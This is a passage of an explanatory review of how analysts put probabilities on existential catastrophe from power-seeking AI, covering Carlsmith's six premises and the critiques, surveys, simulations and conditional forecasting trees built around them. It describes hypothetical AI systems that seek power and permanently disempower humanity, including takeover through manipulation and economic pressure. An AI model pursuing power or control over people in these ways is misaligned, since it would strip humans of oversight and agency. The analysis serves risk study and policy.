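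The original tree had no probabilities. Its boxes are either true or false, because many of the values were highly uncertain and rigorous estimates would have needed much more research. A year later, in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) showed how to add probabilities. They used a published disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which was partly about how well people could evaluate an AI's values. They treated the two positions as two sets of estimates for the same tree, which an analyst can weight and combine. The example illustrates the method and shouldn't be read as a measurement of the risk.

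### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) assigns a probability to every step of its argument. Joseph Carlsmith was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds work on AI risk. His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what power over people would let them do. If such a system has the wrong goals, it may seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.

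| By 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
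| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure was mainly Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. He gave the second premise a 20% chance of being false because specialized tools that do not plan in the relevant sense might do most of the work. He found the third premise the hardest to judge. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, but also expected some developers to be overconfident or to take the risk knowingly. On the fourth, he thought smaller failures would probably come first and warn people, but he was pessimistic about international coordination. The fifth premise, the end of human control, goes far beyond $1 trillion in damage, which is the cost of about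 six Hurricane Katrinas.

Carlsmith asked readers to treat these figures as very tentative. When he entered low and then high estimates for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but the note included no new figures for the separate premises.

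The first two premises were forecasts in 2021, but by late 2026 they come close to describing the present. AI systems carry out long tasks as agents, and in parts of mathematics and programming they outperform the best people. Companies spend heavily on making them more capable, and several, including Meta and Alibaba, say they want to build superintelligence. People can still dispute whether any current system understands power as well as the definition requires, but there is little doubt that some companies want to build one that does.

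If the first two premises are set to 100% and the other four stay as they were, the product nearly doubles, to 9.9%. However, the other four should probably change too. Carlsmith put only 40% on the third premise partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress on safety. If the systems arrive after five or ten years, developers will have had much less time. The phrase "by 2070" covers both cases, so the chain does not distinguish between them.

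### What multiplication does to the numbers

The product depends heavily on how many steps there are and how confident people are willing to be about each. This table gives the result when every step has the same probability:

| Probability of each step | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 34% | 12% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% |

Someone who gives each of Carlsmith's premises 90% gets a 53% chance of catastrophe, ten times his figure. They might be surprised that the total is so low, since they found every step very likely. The number of steps is also partly the analyst's choice. Someone who splits a 50% step in two has to give the parts probabilities that multiply to 50%, such as 71% each. If they instead estimate each part separately and give both 50%, they halve the total without having learned anything new about AI.

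Dependence between the steps matters just as much. When two steps each have a probability of 50%, the probability of both is 25% if they are independent, 50% if they always occur together, and zero if they never do. The conditional probability of the second step given the first is 50%, 100% and 0% in these three cases, and estimating it is the difficult part.

An invented example shows how far off an estimate can be. Suppose AI abilities will grow either suddenly or gradually, with even odds. Three later steps each have a probability of 90% if growth is sudden and 10% if it is gradual. Considered separately, each step has a probability of 50%, and a careless analyst would multiply these to get 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of the two cases:

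½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 0.365.

That is nearly three times as much. It is the product of the conditional probabilities, which are 50% for the first step, 82% for the second and 89% for the third. They rise because each step that comes true is evidence that growth was sudden.

Conditional probabilities can also fall along the chain. A disaster that costs $1 trillion would frighten governments, which might then ban the systems that caused it. In that case, the fourth premise coming true would make the fifth less likely.

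The total probability of catastrophe is higher if there are routes that the tree leaves out. Suppose a second, independent route, such as a small group using AI to seize power, has a probability of 5%. By the OR rule, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.051 + 0.05 − 0.051 × 0.05, or about 9.8%, almost double the original 5.1%.

Carlsmith acknowledges in his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that the product of his six premises, 5%, is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, although a reader who commented on the draft objected that he treated it as the whole risk. He would add a percentage point or two for cases the premises leave out, such as somebody deploying a dangerous system by accident or building one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He also left out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, because they were not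 his subject, so anyone who quotes the 5% as the total risk from AI is misusing it.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Such chains were criticized for producing misleadingly low numbers before Carlsmith's report. In 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* criticized a forecast about Donald Trump by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president, and gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put it at 74%.

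Yudkowsky thought that such forecasts usually combine several mistakes. People fail to condition on the earlier steps. Even those who know the rule find it hard to imagine Trump having won four stages and then change their view of him as much as they would after watching it happen. People also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, particularly if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence, so each added stage lowers their estimate for the final outcome. And they forget that the outcome may be reachable in other ways, so some of the listed stages may not be necessary.

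Trump's success is weak evidence against a forecast of 2%, because events with a 2% chance happen one time in 50. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, since it shows that Silver did not adjust his later figures for what the earlier wins would reveal. But it is one example, and Yudkowsky picked it after the fact. He also attacked Kaufman's breakdown of the chances that cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and readers who took his side complained that the word "fallacy" lets people dismiss any staged estimate without finding an error in it. One of them had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, and recalled that the best forecasters there broke questions into stages all the time.

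Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, applied the criticism to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that people who try to seem reasonably uncertain will drift towards 50% on each step, so their total for *n* steps will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares worried that the 5% figure mainly reflected the multi-step format.

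Soares then tried the exercise. He gave the steps in a three-step version of the argument 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He got 69% with the six premises, even though he had warned about this effect a few paragraphs earlier. He thought even 77% was somewhat too low.

His remedy was to write the opposite chain as well. Perhaps humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take safety seriously and are competent at it. Someone who assigns 50%, 75% and 60% to these conditions gets a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Assigning moderate probabilities to each step therefore produces a low risk from one chain and a high risk from the other.

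Carlsmith had expected some of this criticism. The report includes a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. As he admits, this is a fairly weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. His better argument is that some outcomes require many separate things to happen, and an analyst who combines them into one or two premises hides this.

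In replies published alongside Soares's comments, he argued that some probabilities really are products of small numbers, such as the chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thought a good breakdown should have one step for each separate requirement of the event, and that a factor driving several steps should become a step itself. He also objected that the survival chain includes unnecessary conditions, since humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. But he was considering a higher figure for the fifth premise, because a world in which AI has already done $1 trillion of damage may be one in which it can do far worse.

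Carlsmith is right about the method, because the product of correct conditional probabilities is always correct. Soares objects to how people estimate those probabilities, and his own 69% supports the objection. Soares and Yudkowsky both recommend considering more routes to catastrophe, but adding them can inflate the estimate, because many small probabilities under an OR gate add up quickly. In Barrett and Baum's tree, each approach to safe goals has ten boxes below it, any one of which is enough to make it fail. If a cautious analyst puts 5% on each and treats them as independent, the approach has a 40% chance of failing. Reluctance to write a probability as low as 0.5% can therefore inflate the estimated risk, just as reluctance to write one as high as 99% can lower it.

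### What the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of Carlsmith's draft, and twelve reviewers published theirs with estimates. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to 21 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over months or a few years. Their combined estimate was 1%.

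The table includes the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest total, and the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo. The superforecasters' row shows the median for each premise. Where the last two columns differ, people did not accept the product of their own numbers.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
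| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |

This is good evidence that the chain helps to locate disagreements that the totals alone don't show. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their total was lower mainly because they thought people would bring misaligned AI under control, even after a disaster costing $1 trillion. Their figure for that premise was an eighth of Carlsmith's, while Kokotajlo's was more than double Carlsmith's. Thorstad's total is so small mostly because of the third and fifth premises.

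The sixth premise differs from the others because forecasting skill does not settle it. Nearly everyone in the table who gave it a low probability would have to explain how the future could still be good if humans had permanently lost power. The superforecasters' 40% is substantially a judgement about values, and it cuts the product of their estimates by more than half.

The reviews also provide a small test of the multiple-stage fallacy. Kokotajlo's numbers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Garfinkel reported the 0.4% that his figures implied, but it surprised him, and he would have guessed a couple of per cent. The superforecasters' combined total was five times the product of their medians, although a product of medians need not equal the median of everyone's products. In these three cases and in Soares's, multiplying the steps gave a lower number than the direct judgement,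 as the critics predict. This does not show which number is better. People's direct judgements may be too high because they don't notice how many things have to go wrong, which is the reason for breaking an argument into steps.

Closer reading resolved few of these differences. Carlsmith reviewed the superforecasters' arguments and moved only slightly towards their estimate. He thought the dispute was often about how much weight to give considerations that both sides already knew.

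### What the trees offer a policymaker

Barrett and Baum included five interventions in their tree. Carlsmith deliberately did not address which interventions to choose, but the reasons he gives for his probabilities suggest several. Research could make safe systems easier to build, and liability could make systems of doubtful safety less attractive to deploy. Both affect the third premise. International agreements could reduce the pressure to deploy early, which affects the fourth. Quick action after the first failures could lower the probabilities of the fourth and fifth.

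A chain of this kind identifies where policy could reduce the risk but cannot rank the options, because a single AND gate joins all its premises. Carlsmith's 5.1% falls to about 2.6% whether research halves the probability of the third premise or a treaty halves that of the fourth. To choose between them, an official would need to know how much each measure would lower the probability of its premise and what it would cost, and Carlsmith's figures include neither. Barrett and Baum's tree is slightly more informative because it has OR gates. Blocking one way to build a seed AI achieves little while the others remain open, but reliable containment would help against all of them.

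Measures that affect several steps at once are hard to represent in either tree. For example, a government might require developers to prove mathematically that an AI's goals are safe before they launch it. This should make unsafe goals less likely, but it would also delay the launch, and Barrett and Baum note that a developer in a race may have reasons to launch early. If the rule binds only careful developers, a careless one may finish first. Barrett and Baum's tree has a box for somebody building a seed AI, but it doesn't show developers speeding up in response to each other. Carlsmith describes such a race in his text, with less responsible companies moving first and the rest under pressure to follow, but in his chain it is only one of many reasons for the 65% he assigns to the fourth premise.

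Responses over time are just as hard to represent, because each step in a tree happens only once. Developers release one system after another, and a failure in one may lead to recalls, new laws or a ban that changes the odds for the next. Carlsmith calls these "corrective feedback loops" and thinks they could well be enough to prevent a catastrophe, though he finds them difficult to analyse in detail. Jackson and colleagues consider this a general weakness of current risk models, which cannot handle the number of variables involved or how they interact. Representing a race requires a model in which developers and governments react to one another over time, so adding more steps to a tree would not help much.

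Much of the dispute between Carlsmith and Soares is about how governments would respond to a warning about AI. Soares calls COVID-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and bets that governments will still not stop the research that makes viruses more dangerous. He expects them to waste a warning about AI too, if they get one at all. Carlsmith finds the comparison fairly compelling, but replies that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters, turned several countries against nuclear power.

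## How uncertainty in the steps changes the result

Someone who puts 40% on one of Carlsmith's premises is rarely sure of that figure, and might also consider 10% or 80% reasonable. An analyst can allow for this by replacing each single number with a range and running a Monte Carlo simulation. When one analyst did this in 2022, the risk of an AI catastrophe seemed to fall from almost 19% to 1.6%, but the fall depended entirely on the choice of average.

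### Mean and median

Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 1% or 90%. There are three cases:

| Probabilities of the two steps | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1% | 25% | 0.01% |
| One 1%, the other 90% | 50% | 0.9% |
| Both 90% | 25% | 81% |

The median risk, with half the possibilities on either side, is 0.9%. The mean is 0.25 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.009 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.207, or about 21%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The risk is probably below 1%, as it is in three cases out of four. But out of 1,000 such situations, about 207 would end in catastrophe, nearly all of them from the last row.

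A decision based on expected harm requires the mean probability. If the catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the expected harm is $207 million, and a safeguard that reliably prevents it is well worth $50 million. An official who used the median would put the expected harm at $9 million and reject the safeguard.

The full distribution is still useful because it shows how much an official could gain by learning more. Suppose a study could reveal which row of the table is true. The official would then buy the safeguard only in the last row, and the expected cost, including the harm that remains in the other rows, would fall from $50 million to about $17 million. The study is therefore worth up to $33 million. If the risk were known to be exactly 20.7%, the mean would be the same, but the study would reveal nothing new.

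### Bates's survey and simulation

Alex Bates, a health economist, wrote *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) for a contest in which the Future Fund, a charitable fund, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), and gave 3% as an example of a figure that would greatly change its plans.

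Bates adapted Carlsmith's premises to the fund's question by taking the invention of AGI as given and adding a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately order an AI to do something catastrophic. Forty-two readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk filled in the survey, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert.

| Step, if the earlier ones hold | All | Experts |
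|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
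| **Product** | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| **Direct answer about the total** | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The two groups differed mainly on the fifth step, whether people could still stop an AI that had begun to cause serious damage. The superforecasters had also disagreed with Carlsmith most sharply on this step.

Bates then ran a simulation using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord applied in 2018 to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in so large a universe. Each run picks one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another's to the second, and so on, then multiplies the six answers. In 5,000 runs, just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

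The products cluster near zero because a low answer has more effect than a high one. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one is 10% instead, the product falls to 0.8%, and changing another to 100% raises it only to 1.3%. The pattern persisted when Bates merged some of the steps and when the simulation used estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers instead of the survey answers.

### The dispute over the 1.6%

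The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, an analyst converts each of the 5,000 products *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds together, takes the 5,000th root, and converts the answer back into a probability. The ordinary mean of the same products was about 9.6%.

Commenters on the essay objected that the 1.6% figure could not be right, even if everything else in the essay was. Bates reported a 7.6% chance that the true risk is above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the total probability.

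Another commenter proposed a game in which you win if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or one that lands heads 98% of the time. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and the mean is 25%. A bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a 9% chance of winning, which would make the bet appear to lose $11 on average.

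Bates replied that any average is only a snapshot of the distribution, and expressed only a weak preference for the geometric mean. The geometric mean has some support as a way to pool several people's forecasts of the same event, because it has done well in large comparisons of pooling methods. But the essay treats each product as the risk in a world we might live in, and the probability of catastrophe across those worlds is the arithmetic mean of their risks.

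Bates also acknowledged switching methods partway through the calculation. The 18.7% comes from averaging the answers to each question and then multiplying, while the 1.6% comes from multiplying first and then averaging. With arithmetic means, the two orders give almost the same result, 9.7% and 9.6% respectively.

Another objection is that mixing different people's answers can distort the result. Suppose Aida gives each of the six steps 10% and Bjorn gives each 99%. Aida's total is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so the mean of their totals is 47%. If a simulation picks Aida's or Bjorn's answer at random, separately for each step, the mean falls to 0.545⁶, or 2.6%. Most of the simulated sets of answers combine Aida's view of some steps with Bjorn's view of others, but the two probably disagree because of one underlying difference in how they see AI.

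Bates called this the strongest argument against the method, but found only modest correlations between respondents' answers and thought the effect was tolerable when estimates already vary tenfold. The problem appears larger than that, because the ordinary mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, slightly above the Future Fund's own 15%, when Bates kept each respondent's six answers together. The geometric mean of 1.6% is also an odd summary of what respondents believed, since almost all of them thought the risk was higher. It depended on a few very low answers, and rose to about 7% when Bates removed the lowest tenth of the estimates at a commenter's suggestion.

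A survey that measures disagreement between people does not show what each person is uncertain about. One respondent might think survival is pure luck, with even odds. Another might think making AI safe is either very easy or nearly impossible, and that the two are equally likely. Both would answer 50%, and the simulation would treat them the same, but only the second believes there are low-risk and high-risk worlds to tell apart.

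This matters for Bates's advice to funders, which was to spend more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world and to prepare a separate strategy for each. Bates compared this to buying a house in an area where some houses have bad wiring. A house wired by a bad electrician has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and any other house has a 1% chance. The owner should find out who did the wiring instead of preparing for an average risk of 10%. This advice is sound if the respondents disagree about a fixed fact, such as how hard the technical problem is. But some of them may have given a high figure because they expected careless developers to get the technology, and a government might be able to prevent that. So a high chance that we live in a low-risk world does not show that reducing the risk is a poor use of money.

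The Future Fund soon ceased to exist, but Open Philanthropy ran a successor to its contest. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) said the contest aimed to find considerations that could affect the funder's views. Bates was one of the six winners. Schukraft told a reader that the winning entries, collectively, had not changed the judges' views very much.

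### The Analytica model

The MTAIR project published its map without the outcome probabilities it had planned to calculate, but later produced a smaller model that calculates one such probability. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents this model as a web page where users can change the inputs and inspect every calculation. The team built it in Analytica, a program for influence diagrams, and hoped it would help people who disagree discuss specific assumptions, as an earlier model had done in a dispute over California's oil platforms.

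Users set six sliders, one for each of Carlsmith's premises, or load his reviewers' estimates. They can also enter "outside views", judgements based on comparable cases instead of a chain of steps. One outside view is that a more intelligent species tends to displace others. Another is that past predictions of catastrophe and of revolutionary technologies have often been wrong. Users then choose how much weight to give each reviewer, their own estimates and the outside views. A weight of 3 on Carlsmith's chain, for example, makes it count three times as much as the outside views. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which gave the outside views more influence than the default did.

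To represent disagreement among the reviewers, the model converts their answers to each question into log odds and fits a bell curve to them. It then draws independently from each of the six curves. Half of the resulting totals are below 1%, and about a tenth are above 15%.

The most useful result comes from a sensitivity test. The team started with Carlsmith's own six figures and gradually widened the uncertainty around all of them. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean barely moved. It fell very slightly because the team held the median of each input constant as it widened the range, and it would not have fallen at all if they had held the mean constant. The reason is a standard identity:

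E[*xy*] = E[*x*] × E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*).

E stands for the mean, and cov stands for the covariance, which measures how much *x* and *y* tend to be high or low together. If *x* and *y* are independent, the covariance is zero and the mean of their product depends only on their two means, however uncertain each estimate is.

The team concluded that the apparent fall in risk is "only an illusion" for any decision based on expected value. Reversing the two-step example shows this. If both steps are necessary for survival instead of catastrophe, the median risk is 99.1%, so the same uncertainty that seemed to lower the risk now seems to raise it. The mean risk is 79%, the same as if each step had a probability of 45.5% with no uncertainty.

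The Fermi paradox differs from Carlsmith's chain because it concerns the chance that there are no other civilizations within reach. If a coin toss decides whether there are ten billion of them or none, the mean is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone. Wide uncertainty about their number therefore makes it less surprising to find none. In Carlsmith's chain, the uncertain quantity is itself a probability, so a coin toss between a 3% risk and a 33% risk amounts to an 18% risk.

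The team left the covariances out of the model, although they thought these were probably not zero. If the covariances are positive, the mean risk is higher than the model's figure.

### When the steps themselves are in doubt

None of these calculations accounts for structural uncertainty. Workshop participants described takeovers that don't fit Carlsmith's fourth premise, such as one in which AI systems gain control through manipulation and economic pressure without first doing $1 trillion of damage. Widening the range for that premise would not account for such a case.

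One remedy is to build several models and average their results, weighted by how plausible each seems. Carlsmith's chain gives 5.1%, and Soares's survival chain gives 77.5%. Someone who gives the first a weight of 90% and the second 10% should put the risk at 12.3%. This modest doubt about the structure more than doubles the first chain's estimate, so an analyst may learn more by building a second model than by refining the numbers in the first.

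Bates changed the structure in a different way in a second essay, an entry for Open Philanthropy's contest. Carlsmith's chain has a deadline of 2070 but otherwise doesn't account for time. Bates compared it to a hurdles race with one runner, in which the only question is whether the runner finishes. The second essay adds other runners, so a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI competes with a complete solution to the safety problem and with unrelated disasters, such as a pandemic or a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Whichever happens first determines the outcome.

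For each run, the simulation picks dates at random from the earlier survey. Bates fixed the probability of each step at its mean, so that any change in the result had to come from the new structure. The risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. The median respondent expected a solution in 2060 and a catastrophe a few years before that, so the solution would always arrive too late in a model that used only the median dates. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first. Part of the fall doesn't reflect greater safety, because in some runs another disaster happens before AI can cause one.

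A model with dates can be used to estimate the effect of a pause. Moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk from uncontrolled AI, and each year of delay raised the chance of a good outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, though Bates had little confidence in the second figure. These estimates assume that safety research progresses with time. If progress depends more on money, or on having advanced systems to study, a pause achieves less. The dates are also from 2022, and AI has advanced very quickly since. Time makes less difference in the model when catastrophe could come soon.

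The race in this model is between outcomes, so it doesn't include rival developers. Bates suggested adding them to examine what would happen if American companies paused and companies elsewhere did not. An invented example shows how much the answer could depend on the model's structure. A careful company plans to launch a dangerous system in 2030 with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a careless rival plans to launch in 2032 with a 30% risk. Each year that either company delays its launch lowers the risk from that launch by one percentage point. The table compares the assumption that only the first launch matters with the assumption that each launch carries an independent risk.

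| | Only the first launch matters | Every launch carries a risk |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 10% | 37% |
| Both pause for five years | 5% | 29% |
| Only the careful company pauses for five years | 30% | 33.5% |

A pause by both companies lowers the risk whether the first system to launch decides everything or every launch is dangerous in itself. If only the careful company pauses, the risk triples under the first assumption, because the pause lets its careless rival launch first, and falls slightly under the second. Even under the first assumption, the careful company could safely pause for one year because it has a two-year lead, and this would reduce the risk to 9%. An official considering a pause by the careful company alone would need to know the size of its lead and whether a safe system that launches first would protect people from a dangerous one that follows.

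## Conditional trees and the search for what would change minds

Bates advised funders to find out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. Funders and officials can't wait until 2100 to learn this, so they need questions that events will answer sooner and whose answers would change their estimates. A tree can help them find such questions. They start from the distant outcome and look for earlier events that would make it more or less likely. The resulting list of events to watch for matters much more than the tree's overall probability.

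McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, who work with the Forecasting Research Institute, tried this on AI risk between May 2022 and October 2023 and reported the work in *Conditional Trees* (2024).

### How the researchers built the trees

Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the study defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They then named an event, usually by 2030, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change their estimate a lot. Supposing that it happened, they named another event by 2050 that would change their estimate again, and then one by 2070. Each event became a node in a small tree, with a new estimate of the probability of extinction. The tree is a simplified Bayesian network, and interviewees learned the basics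 in about ten minutes.

Most of the ideas were too vague to check. For example, "major progress in interpretability by 2030" (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI system) leaves room to argue about what counts as major. A team of writers turned the ideas into 75 questions with detailed criteria for a yes answer. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and 13 of the new questions were eventually judged for about 20 minutes each.

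The 21 experts interviewed were not a cross-section of the field. The researchers found them through their own funders and contacts, and 13 of them put the risk of extinction above 10%.

### How to measure whether a question is informative

McCaslin and colleagues score a question by its value of information, which measures how much the answer would change someone's estimate on average. Let U be the distant outcome and C a yes to the nearer question. Then

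VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U)),

where D measures how far a new probability *q* is from the old one, *p*:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose an official puts the risk at 10%, and would raise this to 20% after a yes and lower it to 5% after a no. The two new estimates must average back to 10%, because anyone who expects their estimate to rise on average should raise it today. This fixes the chance of a yes at one third, since ⅓ × 20% + ⅔ × 5% = 10%. With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.0193 for a yes and 0.0073 for a no, so

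VOI = ⅓ × 0.0193 + ⅔ × 0.0073 = 0.0113.

That number is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers divide it by the score of a perfect question, one that reveals whether U will happen. The perfect score is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), or 0.141 for a prior of 10%. The official's question therefore scores 8%, meaning its answer would remove an average of 8% of the official's uncertainty about U.

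Frightening events often get low scores because they are unlikely. An event with only a 1% chance of happening that would raise the same official's estimate from 10% to 50% scores 1.6%.

### Which questions scored highest

The superforecasters who scored the questions put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average. A separate group of 11 experts, who put it at 17%, each scored a random selection of the questions. The table shows average scores as a percentage of the maximum.

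| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response does not reduce the danger | 6.3% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
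| By 2030, experts believe that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2070, spending on AI is high, experts find it very hard to make AI safe, and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AGI exists that is both capable and aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people intend | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters also scored ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, such as whether an AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test before 2030. Nine of the 13 new questions scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

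This comparison favours the new questions, because the researchers picked most of them for high scores in the quick first round but picked the website questions for popularity. As a check, they also included two new questions drawn at random from the low-rated half. Among superforecasters, these scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the website questions. Expert interviews therefore seem to produce good questions only if someone then sorts them.

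The ranking within the table is also fragile. The 3.6% for AI systems that shut people out of ordinary life comes mostly from one superforecaster, who gave this a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven average about 0.5%. With so few people, none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

Experts and superforecasters both scored 13 questions, including two from the websites. Three ranked in the top half for both groups: AI systems that shut people out, the shutdown of a power-seeking AI, and high spending with little safety. The groups had nearly opposite views on four others. If there is no aligned AGI by 2070, the experts would raise their estimate of extinction risk by about half, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that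 the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all.

It was also hard to guess what would change the experts' minds. The researchers asked five colleagues who had worked closely with such experts to predict which questions the experts would find informative. For the 2030 questions, the colleagues' ratings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' own.

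Seven of the superforecasters then completed a full tree, with an estimate for each of the 16 combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions. Two of them had since revised their estimates upwards, which raised the group's average estimate of the risk to 0.94%. If all four events happened, including the million deaths and the feasible pathogens, that average would rise by a factor of 10.7, to about 10%, which is still lower than the experts' existing estimate.

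### Eight weeks of argument

In a companion project, the institute asked people who disagreed about AI risk to look for such questions together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the project an adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. It ran in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

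The two groups argued on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarize the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

| Median estimate | Before | After |
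|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The discussion contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well either, since in a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did.

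Scholars who have tried adversarial collaboration report more movement in beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of them said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. But some of those scholars had run studies together that showed when each side's intuition held. The AI groups could not test outcomes in 2100 by experiment, and could only predict how they would react to future evidence.

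### Why the groups had different cruxes

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent ten minutes forecasting on each of 33 of them and about an hour on each of four. The table shows some of the most and least informative cruxes, with each group's median score as a percentage of the maximum.

| By 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 2.4% | 0% |
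| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.0% | 0% |
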